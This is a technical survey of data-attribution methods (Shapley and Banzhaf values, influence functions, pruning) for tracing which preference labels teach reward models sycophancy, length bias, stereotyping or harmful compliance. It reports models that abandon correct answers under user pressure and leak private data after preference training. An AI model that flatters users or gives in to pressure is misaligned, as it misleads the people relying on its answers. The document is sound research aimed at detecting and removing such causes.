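An evaluator with a stake in the result could look for a utility that favors a chosen group. Suppose A and B work for the developer and C works for a contractor. The developer's auditor announces that a reward model trained on one person's labels isn't worth measuring. This sounds reasonable, and the auditor hasn't falsified anything, but A and B's combined Shapley value for flattery drops from 18.67 to 10.67 and C now shares the blame.

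Diehl and Wilson prove that this kind of search can take little computation compared with calculating the values. If there are only a few defensible utilities, the evaluator can try them all. For small coalitions, a semivalue is a sum over coalition sizes, so the evaluator can pick the most favourable rule for each size separately. When the choice is how heavily to weight errors, a group's total value is linear in the weight on $F$, so the most favourable weight is always at one end of the permitted range and the evaluator has to check only the two ends.

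Groups are as vulnerable to the choice of utility as individuals are. When Diehl and Wilson drew random groups containing a tenth of the data, one choice of utility could raise a whole group's payout, because some members' losses didn't cancel the others' gains. Naggita and LaChance raise the same worry about data markets, where a buyer who controls the algorithm could push down the price.

### Measuring stability as an angle

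*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) proposes a geometric way for an auditor to measure how much a ranking depends on the utility.

Suppose the auditor measures flattery separately on medical and coding questions. Each annotator then has two values, which can be plotted as a point on a plane, such as (4, 1) for annotator $i$ and (3, 3) for $j$. A utility that mixes the two measures corresponds to a direction on the plane, and annotators are ranked by how far their points lie along it. Annotator $i$ leads 4 to 3 if only medical questions count, but $j$ leads 6 to 5 if both count equally. They tie when medical questions count twice as much as coding questions, which corresponds to a direction about 27° from the medical axis.

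The robustness score $R_p$ is the average angle the direction must turn before $p$ pairs swap places, divided by 45°, the largest possible average. The average reaches 45° when all the points lie on one line through the origin, because every pair then swaps at the same moment. A score near 1 means a stable ranking. However, the average covers every direction, including ones no auditor would choose, such as those that reward errors.

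Tamine and colleagues calculated the score for eight classification datasets, with 100 training examples each. The table gives $R_{500}$, where 500 swaps are about a tenth of all pairs. It also gives the Kendall correlation between the ranking under accuracy and the rankings under F1 and log-loss, which penalises a model more for confident mistakes.

| Dataset | $R_{500}$: Shapley | $R_{500}$: Banzhaf | Accuracy–F1: Shapley | Accuracy–F1: Banzhaf | Accuracy–log-loss: Shapley | Accuracy–log-loss: Banzhaf |
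|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | 0.08 | 0.82 | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
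| Pol | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Banzhaf has the higher $R_{500}$ on all eight datasets. On Credit, a turn of about 4° swaps 500 pairs under Shapley, compared with 37° under Banzhaf. However, Shapley is slightly more stable on Breast when $p$ is 1,000 or 1,500, and on Pol its rankings under accuracy and F1 agree better than Banzhaf's.

Tamine and colleagues attribute Banzhaf's advantage to coalition size. On the Titanic dataset, the two basic measures agree best about who contributes in medium-sized coalitions, where Banzhaf puts most of its weight. On the Breast dataset, they agree well at every size, so the choice of semivalue matters less.

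### Why the two studies disagree about Banzhaf

Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings were very stable when the rules for small coalitions changed, but about as unstable as Shapley rankings when the scale or the penalties for errors changed. The first result fits well with Tamine and colleagues' explanation.

The results on changes of scale don't conflict either, because the geometric method assumes that a utility is, at least approximately, a weighted sum of the basic measures. A square root or a logarithm can break that assumption. In the log-loss columns, which show what can happen when it fails, Banzhaf's correlations range only from −0.53 to 0.38, and Shapley's are higher on five of the eight datasets. Accuracy versus log-loss is also the closest comparison to win rate versus margin, since accuracy counts correct choices while log-loss depends on how confident they are. An auditor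 who switches between win rate and margin shouldn't expect Banzhaf to keep the ranking stable.

The results on error costs are harder to reconcile. Net benefit is a weighted sum of two rates, so the geometric method covers it, and Banzhaf should have done better in Diehl and Wilson's tests. One reason it didn't may be that they recorded the gap between each point's best and worst rank over 100 utilities, which is sensitive to sampling error. Tamine and colleagues reused the same sampled coalitions for every utility, which removes much of that error. They also adjusted each classifier's cutoff so that a set share of its predictions were positive, which limits how much one of their two basic measures can vary and may itself push the points towards a line. Neither study settles what would happen with a reward model, so an auditor would have to run the check on the actual annotators.

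### How far the defences go

The simplest defence is to fix the utility before anyone sees the values. This stops the auditor from choosing a utility for the result it gives, provided the plan also covers small coalitions, preprocessing and the training procedure. When Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the utility but replaced logistic regression with a small neural network, the average rank correlations between the two sets of values ranged from 0.62 to 0.93 across four datasets. Naggita and LaChance propose a standard card that records such choices. But an auditor can also choose a slanted utility in advance, and a card for one utility doesn't show what values another would have given. Diehl and Wilson therefore suggest that the affected parties agree on the utility, or that a regulator limit the options.

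A stronger defence is to report several utilities and use only the rankings on which they agree. If the developer saves every coalition model's scores on the target set, computing values under a new utility takes only arithmetic. In the example, A and B rank above C under both rules for small coalitions, so an auditor can safely say that they contributed more to the flattery. Whether C reduced the flattery depends on the rule, so the auditor should leave that question open or retrain without C to check. Agreement on ranks doesn't help set payments, which depend on the sizes of the values.

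Some disagreements between utilities are not flaws in the method. If one annotator is more responsible for flattery on medical questions and another for flattery on coding questions, the two utilities measure different things, and the auditor should report both results. The criticism is most serious for incidental choices, such as the minimum coalition size, where nobody involved has a reason to prefer one option.

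Rankings should agree most often when contributors differ greatly in quality. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used Shapley values to choose training data. When many labels were wrong, the chosen subsets did about as well as the best of 50,000 random ones, or better. With clean data, they were little better than average random subsets and sometimes worse. A mislabelled example is usually worse than a correct one whatever else is in the coalition, which is the condition for a ranking to stay the same under any increasing change of scale. An annotator who clicks at random should therefore stand out under most sensible measures of accuracy, while the order of two careful annotators may well depend on the auditor's choices.

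## Finding sycophantic and length-biased labels with influence functions

Computing Shapley and Banzhaf values normally requires training many models, while an influence function needs only the reward model the developer already has. It uses gradients to estimate how the loss on a target set would change if one comparison counted slightly more in training. Min and colleagues used this method to look for labels that favour long or flattering answers.

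### From one label to the loss on a target set

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ comparisons. Suppose comparison $i$ now gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

At the original minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds $\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i$, so the model's weights have to move until the rest of the gradient cancels it. A small move $\Delta$ changes the gradient of the average loss by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Setting $H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i=0$ gives $\Delta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. The loss $L$ on the target set then changes by $\nabla L^\top\Delta$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence:

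$$I_i=-\,\nabla L^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The comparison's gradient, $\nabla\ell_i$, gives the direction and strength of that label's push on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the other comparisons strongly constrain them. The target gradient, $\nabla L$, converts the change in the weights into a change in the target loss. A positive influence therefore means a higher loss on the target set. If the target set ranks correct answers above flattering ones, labels that teach flattery get positive scores.

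In a simple example, a reward model has a single weight $w$, the amount by which it scores the flattering answer above the correct one in every pair. Six of the ten training labels favour the flattering answer and four favour the correct one. Training converges to $w=\ln 1.5=0.41$, which gives the flattering answer a 0.6 probability of being preferred. The target set is one pair whose label favours the correct answer, and the trained model's loss on it is $-\ln 0.4=0.92$.

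The target gradient is 0.6 and the Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The gradient is −0.4 for a flattering label and 0.6 for a correct one, so the influences are

$$I_{\text{flattering}}=-0.6\times\frac{1}{0.24}\times(-0.4)=+1.0\qquad I_{\text{correct}}=-0.6\times\frac{1}{0.24}\times 0.6=-1.5$$

Each comparison has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, which changes the target loss by about $-I_i/n$. With the target loss as the utility, a comparison's leave-one-out value is therefore roughly $I_i/n$. In the example, removing one flattering label lowers the target loss by an estimated 0.100, and retraining on the other nine labels lowers it by 0.105.

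### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. This still leaves 42 million trainable weights, so their Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries.

They avoided computing it with a method from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*. DataInf first replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients, $g_jg_j^\top$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of comparison $j$. In the example this average is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24, which equals the true Hessian. DataInf treats each layer of the network separately and adds a small constant λ to the diagonal, because the matrix usually has no inverse otherwise. Then it swaps two operations, taking the average of many simple inverses instead of the inverse of the average:

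$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_jg_j^\top+\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\bigl(g_jg_j^\top+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}=\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_j\Bigl(I-\frac{g_jg_j^\top}{\lambda+g_j^\top g_j}\Bigr)$$

The calculation now needs only dot products between gradients, but the two sides aren't equal. In the example, with λ at 0.024, the left side is 3.79 and the right side is 4.30, about 14% too high. With one weight, this error multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking, but with millions of weights it can change the ranking.

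Kwon and colleagues measured DataInf's approximation error on RoBERTa-large, a model small enough for them to invert the matrices directly. On one task, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from direct inversion, compared with 0.50 for a method that ignores the Hessian. The correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew from rank 1 to rank 4. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, where direct inversion wasn't feasible, so the evidence for their scores is how well the scores identify biased labels.

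Storage was the other obstacle. One gradient takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 comparisons would need 15.6 terabytes. Without that space, DataInf has to compute the gradients twice. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to 256 KB by shuffling its entries, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, and summing them within 65,536 equal-sized bins. Because they applied the same shuffle and signs to every gradient, the dot product of two compressed gradients still includes the true product of each pair of matching entries. Products of different entries in the same bin get random signs and mostly cancel out.

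For 100,000 comparisons, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and calculating influence took another 92 seconds, while ordinary DataInf took 28.8 hours. In the sycophancy test described below, influence scores computed with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93. An auditor who keeps the compressed gradients can try a new target set, such as one for jargon, by computing gradients for only the new examples.

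### Planting biased labels and looking for them

To know which labels were biased, Min and colleagues added the bias themselves. For the length test, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and marked the longer answer as preferred in a fifth of them. Most of that fifth already favoured the longer answer, so this reversed only 6.56% of all labels.

For the sycophancy test, they used another 15,000 comparisons and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate each answer's sycophancy from 1 to 5. They then reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. In a check on 100 examples, the models' ratings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings, not far below the 0.62 between two people.

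They trained a reward model on each dataset and computed every label's influence on a matching target set. The target set for length bias contained short helpful answers, and the one for sycophancy contained helpful answers without flattery. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label scores higher than a randomly chosen unreversed one, with 0.5 being chance.

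| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low model confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the target set | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance from the target set | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance methods compare the reward model's internal activations on a training comparison with those on the target set. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers directly. Influence scores caught more of the reversed labels at the same rate of false alarms, but both language models are from 2024, so that result is out of date.

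When biased labels are rare, a detector with an AUC of 0.8 can still flag mostly clean labels. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the reversed length labels also flags 34% of the others, so only about 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons, or one in seven, are reversed. Catching the same share of reversed sycophancy labels means flagging more than half the dataset, and only about one in sixteen flagged labels is reversed. Some of the apparent false alarms may be genuine human labels with the same bias, which the test counts as clean. Kwon and colleagues point out that correct labels can also be flagged, because they can have a large influence when the choice is ambiguous. It makes more sense to reread labels from the top of the ranking than to correct everything above a threshold.

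### Flagged labels in the original data

Min and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the original human labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, compared the answers without seeing which one the dataset marked as preferred. They judged the 100 highest-scoring labels and 100 random ones from each dataset.

| Labels | Judged wrong | Judged correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: highest influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
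| Length: random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: highest influence | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Both gaps are more than three times their standard error. But the raters judged only which answer was more helpful, so a "wrong" label isn't necessarily length-biased or sycophantic. They also agreed with more than a third of the flagged labels, so reversing them all automatically would introduce many new errors.

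Retraining tests more directly whether the flagged labels caused the habit. Min and colleagues reversed the highest-scoring labels in the datasets with planted bias and trained new reward models. In the sycophancy test, reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy on the target set from 55.6% to 71.9%. Accuracy on pairs where the better answer was the more sycophantic one fell from 74% to 68%. Accuracy across both kinds of pair rose from about 64% to 70%. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also uses influence scores, but removes comparisons instead of reversing their labels.

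In the length test, reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on the target set, where the shorter answer was better, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% where the longer answer was better. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%, the same as for the model trained on the original labels. These reward models were no better than chance overall, so the gain on the target set looks more like a stronger preference for short answers than an improved ability to identify the better answer. In both the length and sycophancy tests, Min and colleagues measured accuracy on the same pairs they had used to compute the influence scores, so the gains would probably be smaller on new pairs.

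### How much depends on the target set

When Min and colleagues replaced the target set of short answers with one where the better answer was longer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly reversing the ranking. They suggest that the scores may track length more than quality. If the better answer in a target set always differs in the same obvious way, any label that goes against that difference will get a high score, even if the label is correct.

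A simple token count might therefore have done fairly well in the length test, but the study didn't include one as a baseline. Every reversed label favours the longer answer by construction. If 57% to 67% of labels favoured the longer answer before the reversals, as the study's figures suggest, flagging every label that does so would give an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70. Influence functions are more useful for sycophancy, because no simple count can measure it.

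The target set also has to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues kept the HH-RLHF training data but drew 145 target comparisons with short preferred answers from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied and whose answers come from a newer model. The AUC fell to 0.620, about what the model's confidence achieves. The size of the target set mattered less. About 50 well-matched comparisons were enough to detect length bias, and about 100 were enough for sycophancy. An auditor can reasonably write that many by hand, as long as the prompts resemble those the annotators saw.

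### Moving a weaker annotator towards an expert

Min and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could help correct an annotator's criteria. They simulated an expert, Alice, who can label only a few hundred comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both choose the answer with the higher weighted sum of HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice weights correctness at 1.04 and verbosity at −0.33. In one of five versions, Bob weights them at 1.1 and 3, so he tends to choose wordy answers.

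The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Compute each label's influence on the loss on Alice's comparisons.
3. Split Bob's labels at the median score into a helpful half and a harmful half.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the halves using the differences between the two answers' ratings, and give Bob its weights.

Bob's labels initially agreed with Alice's about 73% of the time, and this agreement increased by 15.8%. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, rose by 0.45. The reward model's accuracy on Alice's comparisons improved by only 2.2%. Using the two distance methods instead of influence scores made Bob's labeling worse.

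The experiment assumes that Alice and Bob would give every answer the same four ratings and differ only in how they weigh them. It also assumes that Bob can adopt new numerical weights perfectly. Real annotators may disagree about whether an answer is correct, and they would more likely learn from reading a few flagged examples. Splitting at the median is crude because it treats half of Bob's labels as harmful when only 27% differ from Alice's. Still, the fitted weights describe a pattern in Bob's harmful labels, which is more useful as feedback than a list of thousands of scores.

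### Adding up the scores for one annotator

Min and colleagues scored only single labels, but an auditor whose data include annotator codes can add up one person's scores. The estimated leave-one-out value of annotator $a$, with the target loss as the utility, is

$$V_a\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in a}I_i$$

Summing an annotator's scores can reveal a pattern that is hidden by noise in single scores. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.711 means that reversed labels score about 0.79 standard deviations higher than the others on average. If 30% of one annotator's labels are sycophantic, compared with 4% for everyone else, that annotator's average score is about 0.2 standard deviations above everyone else's. With 67 labels, the standard error of that average is 0.12, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and about 14 of 300 ordinary annotators would score as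 high by chance. With 500 labels, the gap is 4.6 standard errors, which is much less likely to occur by chance.

The sum less reliably predicts the effect of removing all of an annotator's labels. Suppose that in the ten-label example, annotators A and B each supplied three of the flattering labels and C supplied the four correct ones.

| Labels removed | Predicted change in target loss | Actual change |
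|---|---|---|
| one flattering label | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| A's three | −0.30 | −0.36 |
| A's and B's six | −0.60 | −0.92 |
| C's four | +0.60 | no upper limit |

The formula assumes that the remaining labels constrain the weight as strongly as the full set did. Each removal weakens that constraint, so the next removal has a larger effect. Without C, no label opposes the flattering ones, and the weight grows as long as training continues. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large weights, which keeps the change finite.

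*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) tested such sums on logistic regression models by removing groups of similar examples, from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and comparing the predicted effects with those measured by retraining. The sums usually underestimated the effects but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The paper also constructed artificial cases where the prediction had the wrong sign, so good rankings aren't guaranteed.

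One test used real crowdworkers, who had written sentence pairs for MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The rank correlation between each worker's summed influence and the actual effect of removing their work was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict their influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. The correlations are encouraging for ranking annotators, but the classifier was simple and got only about half of its three-way choices right.

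Results for neural networks are less encouraging. In preliminary tests, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that group estimates were fairly accurate for small networks and poor for large ones. A reward model built on a language model is closer to the large networks.

### Corrections for large groups

Researchers have tried several ways to correct estimates of a group's influence that simply sum the influences of its individual examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a second-order term to the estimate of how the model's weights change when the group is removed. On a small logistic regression problem, this helped most when more than a third of the data was removed.

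*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) recomputes the Hessian without the example in question, so the estimate accounts for the curvature that example contributed. In the ten-label example, each label supplies a tenth of the curvature, so the correction divides its score by 0.9. The prediction for removing A improves from −0.30 to −0.33, and the prediction for removing both A and B improves from −0.60 to −0.67, still well short of the actual −0.92. The method still adds the labels' separate scores, so it can't capture how removing A changes the effect of removing B. In tests on logistic regression that removed up to 5% of the data, the correction made predictions much more accurate, especially for models with many weights relative to the number of examples. Reward models have far more weights than comparisons, but the tests didn't include neural networks.

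Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples in the group:

$$\text{change in }L\text{ on removing }S\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\nabla L^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_L\,u_S,\qquad u_S=\sum_{i\in S}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $H_L$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The first term is the ordinary sum. The second is large when the examples move the model in similar directions, as labels from annotators with the same taste would. On six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which used a small image network, this raised the rank correlation with retraining by as much as 0.67.

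Heo and colleagues also used both versions to choose 5% of a pool of training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 57.3 over seven tasks when the examples were chosen with the ordinary scores, 63.0 when they were chosen at random, and 66.9 when they were chosen with the pairwise term. The ordinary scores did worse than random selection probably because the highest-scoring examples tend to be near-copies of one another.

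The pairwise term corrects for the curvature of the target loss but not for errors in the estimated change in the weights. In the ten-label example, the ordinary formula predicts that removing A lowers $w$ by 0.50, but $w$ actually falls by 0.69. Adding the pairwise term changes the prediction for removing A from −0.30 to −0.27, further from the true −0.36.

All these formulas also assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) studies methods that follow the actual training steps instead. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, like the one-run Shapley method described earlier. Accounting for the AdamW optimiser actually used raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.33 to 0.67 on Llama 3.2-1B at a low learning rate. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlation reached only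 0.28. The retraining test skipped one example at a single step, so it doesn't measure how accurately the methods estimate the influence of whole annotators.

Sometimes none of the labels behind a habit stands out individually. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model OLMo-3-7B, which developers had trained directly on preference comparisons. That training raised how often the model gave up a correct answer under user pressure from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues found no examples of this behaviour in the data. In nearly half the comparisons, the preferred answer came from a large, sycophantic model and the rejected one from a small, much less sycophantic model. Training on those comparisons alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing all their labels gave 0.6%. In such a case, rereading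 the 100 highest-scoring comparisons would probably reveal nothing, but comparing whole data sources could still locate the cause.

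## Removing the blamed comparisons, and biases that come from the base model

An attribution score predicts that a reward model would behave differently without certain labels. A developer who acts on the score also needs the model to keep performing well in other respects. When Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest influence scores, the results were good for sycophancy but poor for length. Several groups have tried the simpler remedy of deleting comparisons, but deletion can't remove a bias that was already in the base model, the pretrained language model from which the reward model starts.

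### Removing a tenth of the TL;DR comparisons

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* used TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries. To save computation, the researchers dropped every pair in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, which left about 8,500 pairs. They also dropped the posts being summarised, so the reward model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, could learn which style people liked but could not check whether a summary was accurate.

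They estimated influence with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids inverting the Hessian. It looks for the vector $x$ that solves

$$(H+\lambda I)\,x=\nabla L$$

and improves its guess step by step. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector, which software can compute without storing the matrix. In the earlier example with a single weight, and with λ at 0.01, the equation is 0.25x = 0.6. So x is 2.4, and a flattering label has an influence of −2.4 × (−0.4) = 0.96, close to the 1.0 found without λ. The researchers solved the equation for each of 100 validation pairs and averaged every training comparison's influence over them. They used a fresh batch of 20 comparisons to estimate the Hessian at each step, although the method assumes that the matrix stays the same, so the scores probably contain some extra noise.

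Retraining from the original checkpoint without the most harmful 10% of comparisons, about 850, gave accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than training on the full data. This was the largest gain at any pruning rate, but it amounts to roughly 15 more correct choices on a test set of 1,000 pairs and isn't statistically significant. Removing 15% of the data left accuracy about the same as with the full data.

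The researchers compared influence with random removal and with gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients. With 10% of the comparisons removed, influence did better than both, and gradient similarity did about as well as random removal. But the two scoring methods gave the worst scores to largely the same comparisons, so it is odd that only influence helped, and the difference could be due to chance.

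Removing the comparisons rated most helpful had a much clearer effect. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the top 30% by gradient similarity, and to about 56% when they removed the top 30% by influence score. So the scores do carry information about the data, even though removing the supposedly harmful comparisons hardly improved this model.

### Dropping both ends of the ranking

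Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the comparisons at the helpful end of the ranking are not the best ones to keep, contrary to the assumption behind the TL;DR experiment. They scored comparisons by gradient similarity. The sign is the opposite of that in the influence formula used so far, so a high score means that a comparison pushes the model in the same direction as the validation set.

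They trained two small language models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. At each checkpoint they split the pairs into thirds by score, continued training on one third at a time, and tested the result on 300 other pairs.

- With the lowest third, the loss on the test pairs rose and the average margin between chosen and rejected answers fell below zero.
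- With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. The models were becoming very confident about some pairs and getting worse on many others.
- With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

Zhang and colleagues' truncated influence function keeps a comparison only if its score lies between a lower and an upper cutoff. The highest scores can be unreliable, partly because the validation labels are also human judgements and contain errors. Under simple assumptions, they show that the noise these errors add to a comparison's score grows with the length of its gradient, so comparisons with large gradients can score very high or very low by chance. The middle range also includes pairs that the model already gets right, because they have almost no effect on the weights.

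Truncation is a rule for choosing training data and shouldn't be used to trace a habit. An auditor looking for labels that teach flattery should still start with the most harmful ones. The result is a reason for caution when the auditor then chooses which labels to keep. Keeping only those that agree most strongly with a target set of blunt, correct answers may just teach the new model to reward bluntness.

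Computing exact scores for 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on one H100 chip, even for a model with 1 billion parameters. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues replaced these scores with two quantities that are faster to compute. The first is the drop in a pair's loss when the current model is swapped for a copy trained on the validation set. The second is the implicit reward margin, which is how much more strongly the model already prefers the chosen answer than the reference model does. They kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both, which took five minutes instead of ten hours.

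The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts over those of the same model before DPO.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4's ratings | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by an outside reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by the two cheap scores | 87.1% | 71.5% |
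| The 36% that the cheap scores rejected | 61.2% | 58.3% |

These gains are much larger than the one on TL;DR. But even the rejected pairs produced a model that beat its starting point on this benchmark, so most of them were probably weak training data rather than harmful. The rejected set is also little more than half the size of the selected set, which makes the comparison between them uneven.

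### The same comparisons in different models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same comparison can help one model and harm another. They infer this from the comparisons their method selected for different models, which overlapped more within a model family, such as Pythia, than between families. They did not test this directly by training two models with and without the same single comparison.

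The row for GPT-4's ratings gives a more direct comparison, since that filter doesn't depend on the model being trained and so picks the same pairs for both. On AlpacaEval, it raised Llama's win rate by 2.7 points and left Qwen's unchanged. On Vicuna-Bench, it raised Llama's from 73.8% to 80.3% and lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions and each of these rates has a standard error of about five points.

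A model's capacity seems to matter too. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) classed comparisons as difficult if they had a high validation loss, and found that overly difficult ones made alignment worse. In tests with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models benefited from a higher proportion of difficult comparisons.

A developer auditing annotators may therefore blame the wrong person. Suppose an expert labels only subtle legal questions, and a small reward model can't learn the expert's distinctions. Fitting those labels may damage the model's other judgements, so the expert gets a bad score. With a larger model trained on the same labels, the expert might get a good one. The developer should calculate scores on the model it plans to deploy, or at least on one of the same family and size, and shouldn't reuse an annotator's score for the next base model.

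### Labels that act before the reward model exists

The same comparison can also enter training more than once. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the chosen answers. The second was either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. They tested the models before and after each stage.

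Averaged over the models and both methods, recognition of immoral actions improved by 31%. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in stereotyping is a form of sycophancy, because the test measures whether the model agrees with a biased statement. Most of that rise came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model was involved. An auditor who examined only the reward model would therefore miss most of the rise, even though the annotators' choices decided which answers the language model imitated during fine-tuning.

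To trace these changes, they used DataInf with a different loss for each stage:

- for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary language-modelling loss on the chosen answer
- for PPO, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss, since the reward model is where the comparisons enter
- for DPO, its own loss on the pair

The target set consisted of pairs of the model's own answers, one from before the stage and one from after it. This lets an auditor measure a change in behaviour without first writing ideal answers. A comparison's contribution is its influence with the sign reversed, divided by the largest absolute influence in the dataset. A positive contribution means that the comparison pushed the model in the direction it moved.

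On Pythia-6.9B, the average contribution to stereotyping was 0.064 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.039 for PPO and 0.045 for DPO. For privacy leaks, supervised fine-tuning had the lowest average contribution, at 0.040, compared with 0.088 for PPO and 0.124 for DPO. The privacy figures match the model's behaviour, since most of the increase in leaks came after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues treat this match as support for their method, but it is fairly weak support because they built the target pairs from the observed change, and training data should on average push towards whatever the training produced.

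Dividing by the largest influence also makes a low average ambiguous. It can mean that the data had little effect or that a few comparisons had nearly all the effect. If three comparisons have reversed influences of 4, 2 and −1, their contributions are 1, 0.5 and −0.25, with an average of 0.42. Adding a fourth comparison with a value of 40 lowers the average to 0.28, even though the new comparison has a large influence in the same direction.

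The individual examples are easier to interpret. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen answer begins by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded. Li and colleagues first picked examples that looked harmful and then checked their scores, which mostly agreed with intuition. They propose removing such comparisons but didn't retrain without them to test whether that would help.

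### When filtering works and when it doesn't

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did include retraining. During DPO, the language model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour.

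Results from supervised fine-tuning are mixed. In *Concept Influence*, a model trained on the 5% of examples rated safest was as capable as one trained on the full dataset, and substantially less harmful. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested language-model judges, probes and gradient methods on OLMo, and for most behaviours none beat removing examples at random. One target was the model's tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words, yet removing 10% of the documents, chosen by attribution, didn't make the phrase less common.

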